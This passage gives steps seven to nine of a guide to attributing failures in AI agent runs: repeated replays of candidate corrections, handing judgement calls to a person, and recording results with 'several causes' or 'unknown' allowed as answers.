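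7. **Compare each correction with the original output left in place, at least five times each.** Four successes against none are unlikely to be chance, but three against one could easily be, and a result like that calls for more runs. If the repair is cheap and harmless whatever the cause, skip the replay and make it.
8. **Ask a person when the answer depends on judgement or subject knowledge.** This applies when no replay rescues the run, when several repairs work and the question is who should have caught the mistake, or when it isn't clear what the task required. It also applies whenever the failure hurt somebody. Give the person the trace before the model's diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues' annotators had machine-written summaries to help them find their way, but these contained no opinion about the cause.
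9. **Record the rule, the candidates and the replay results, and allow "several causes" and "unknown" as answers.** *CARE* keeps such a label because a forced answer could lead engineers to retrain a model to work around a broken tool. Count the findings over many failures before redesigning anything, since even methods that are wrong about most single runs can identify the component that fails most often.
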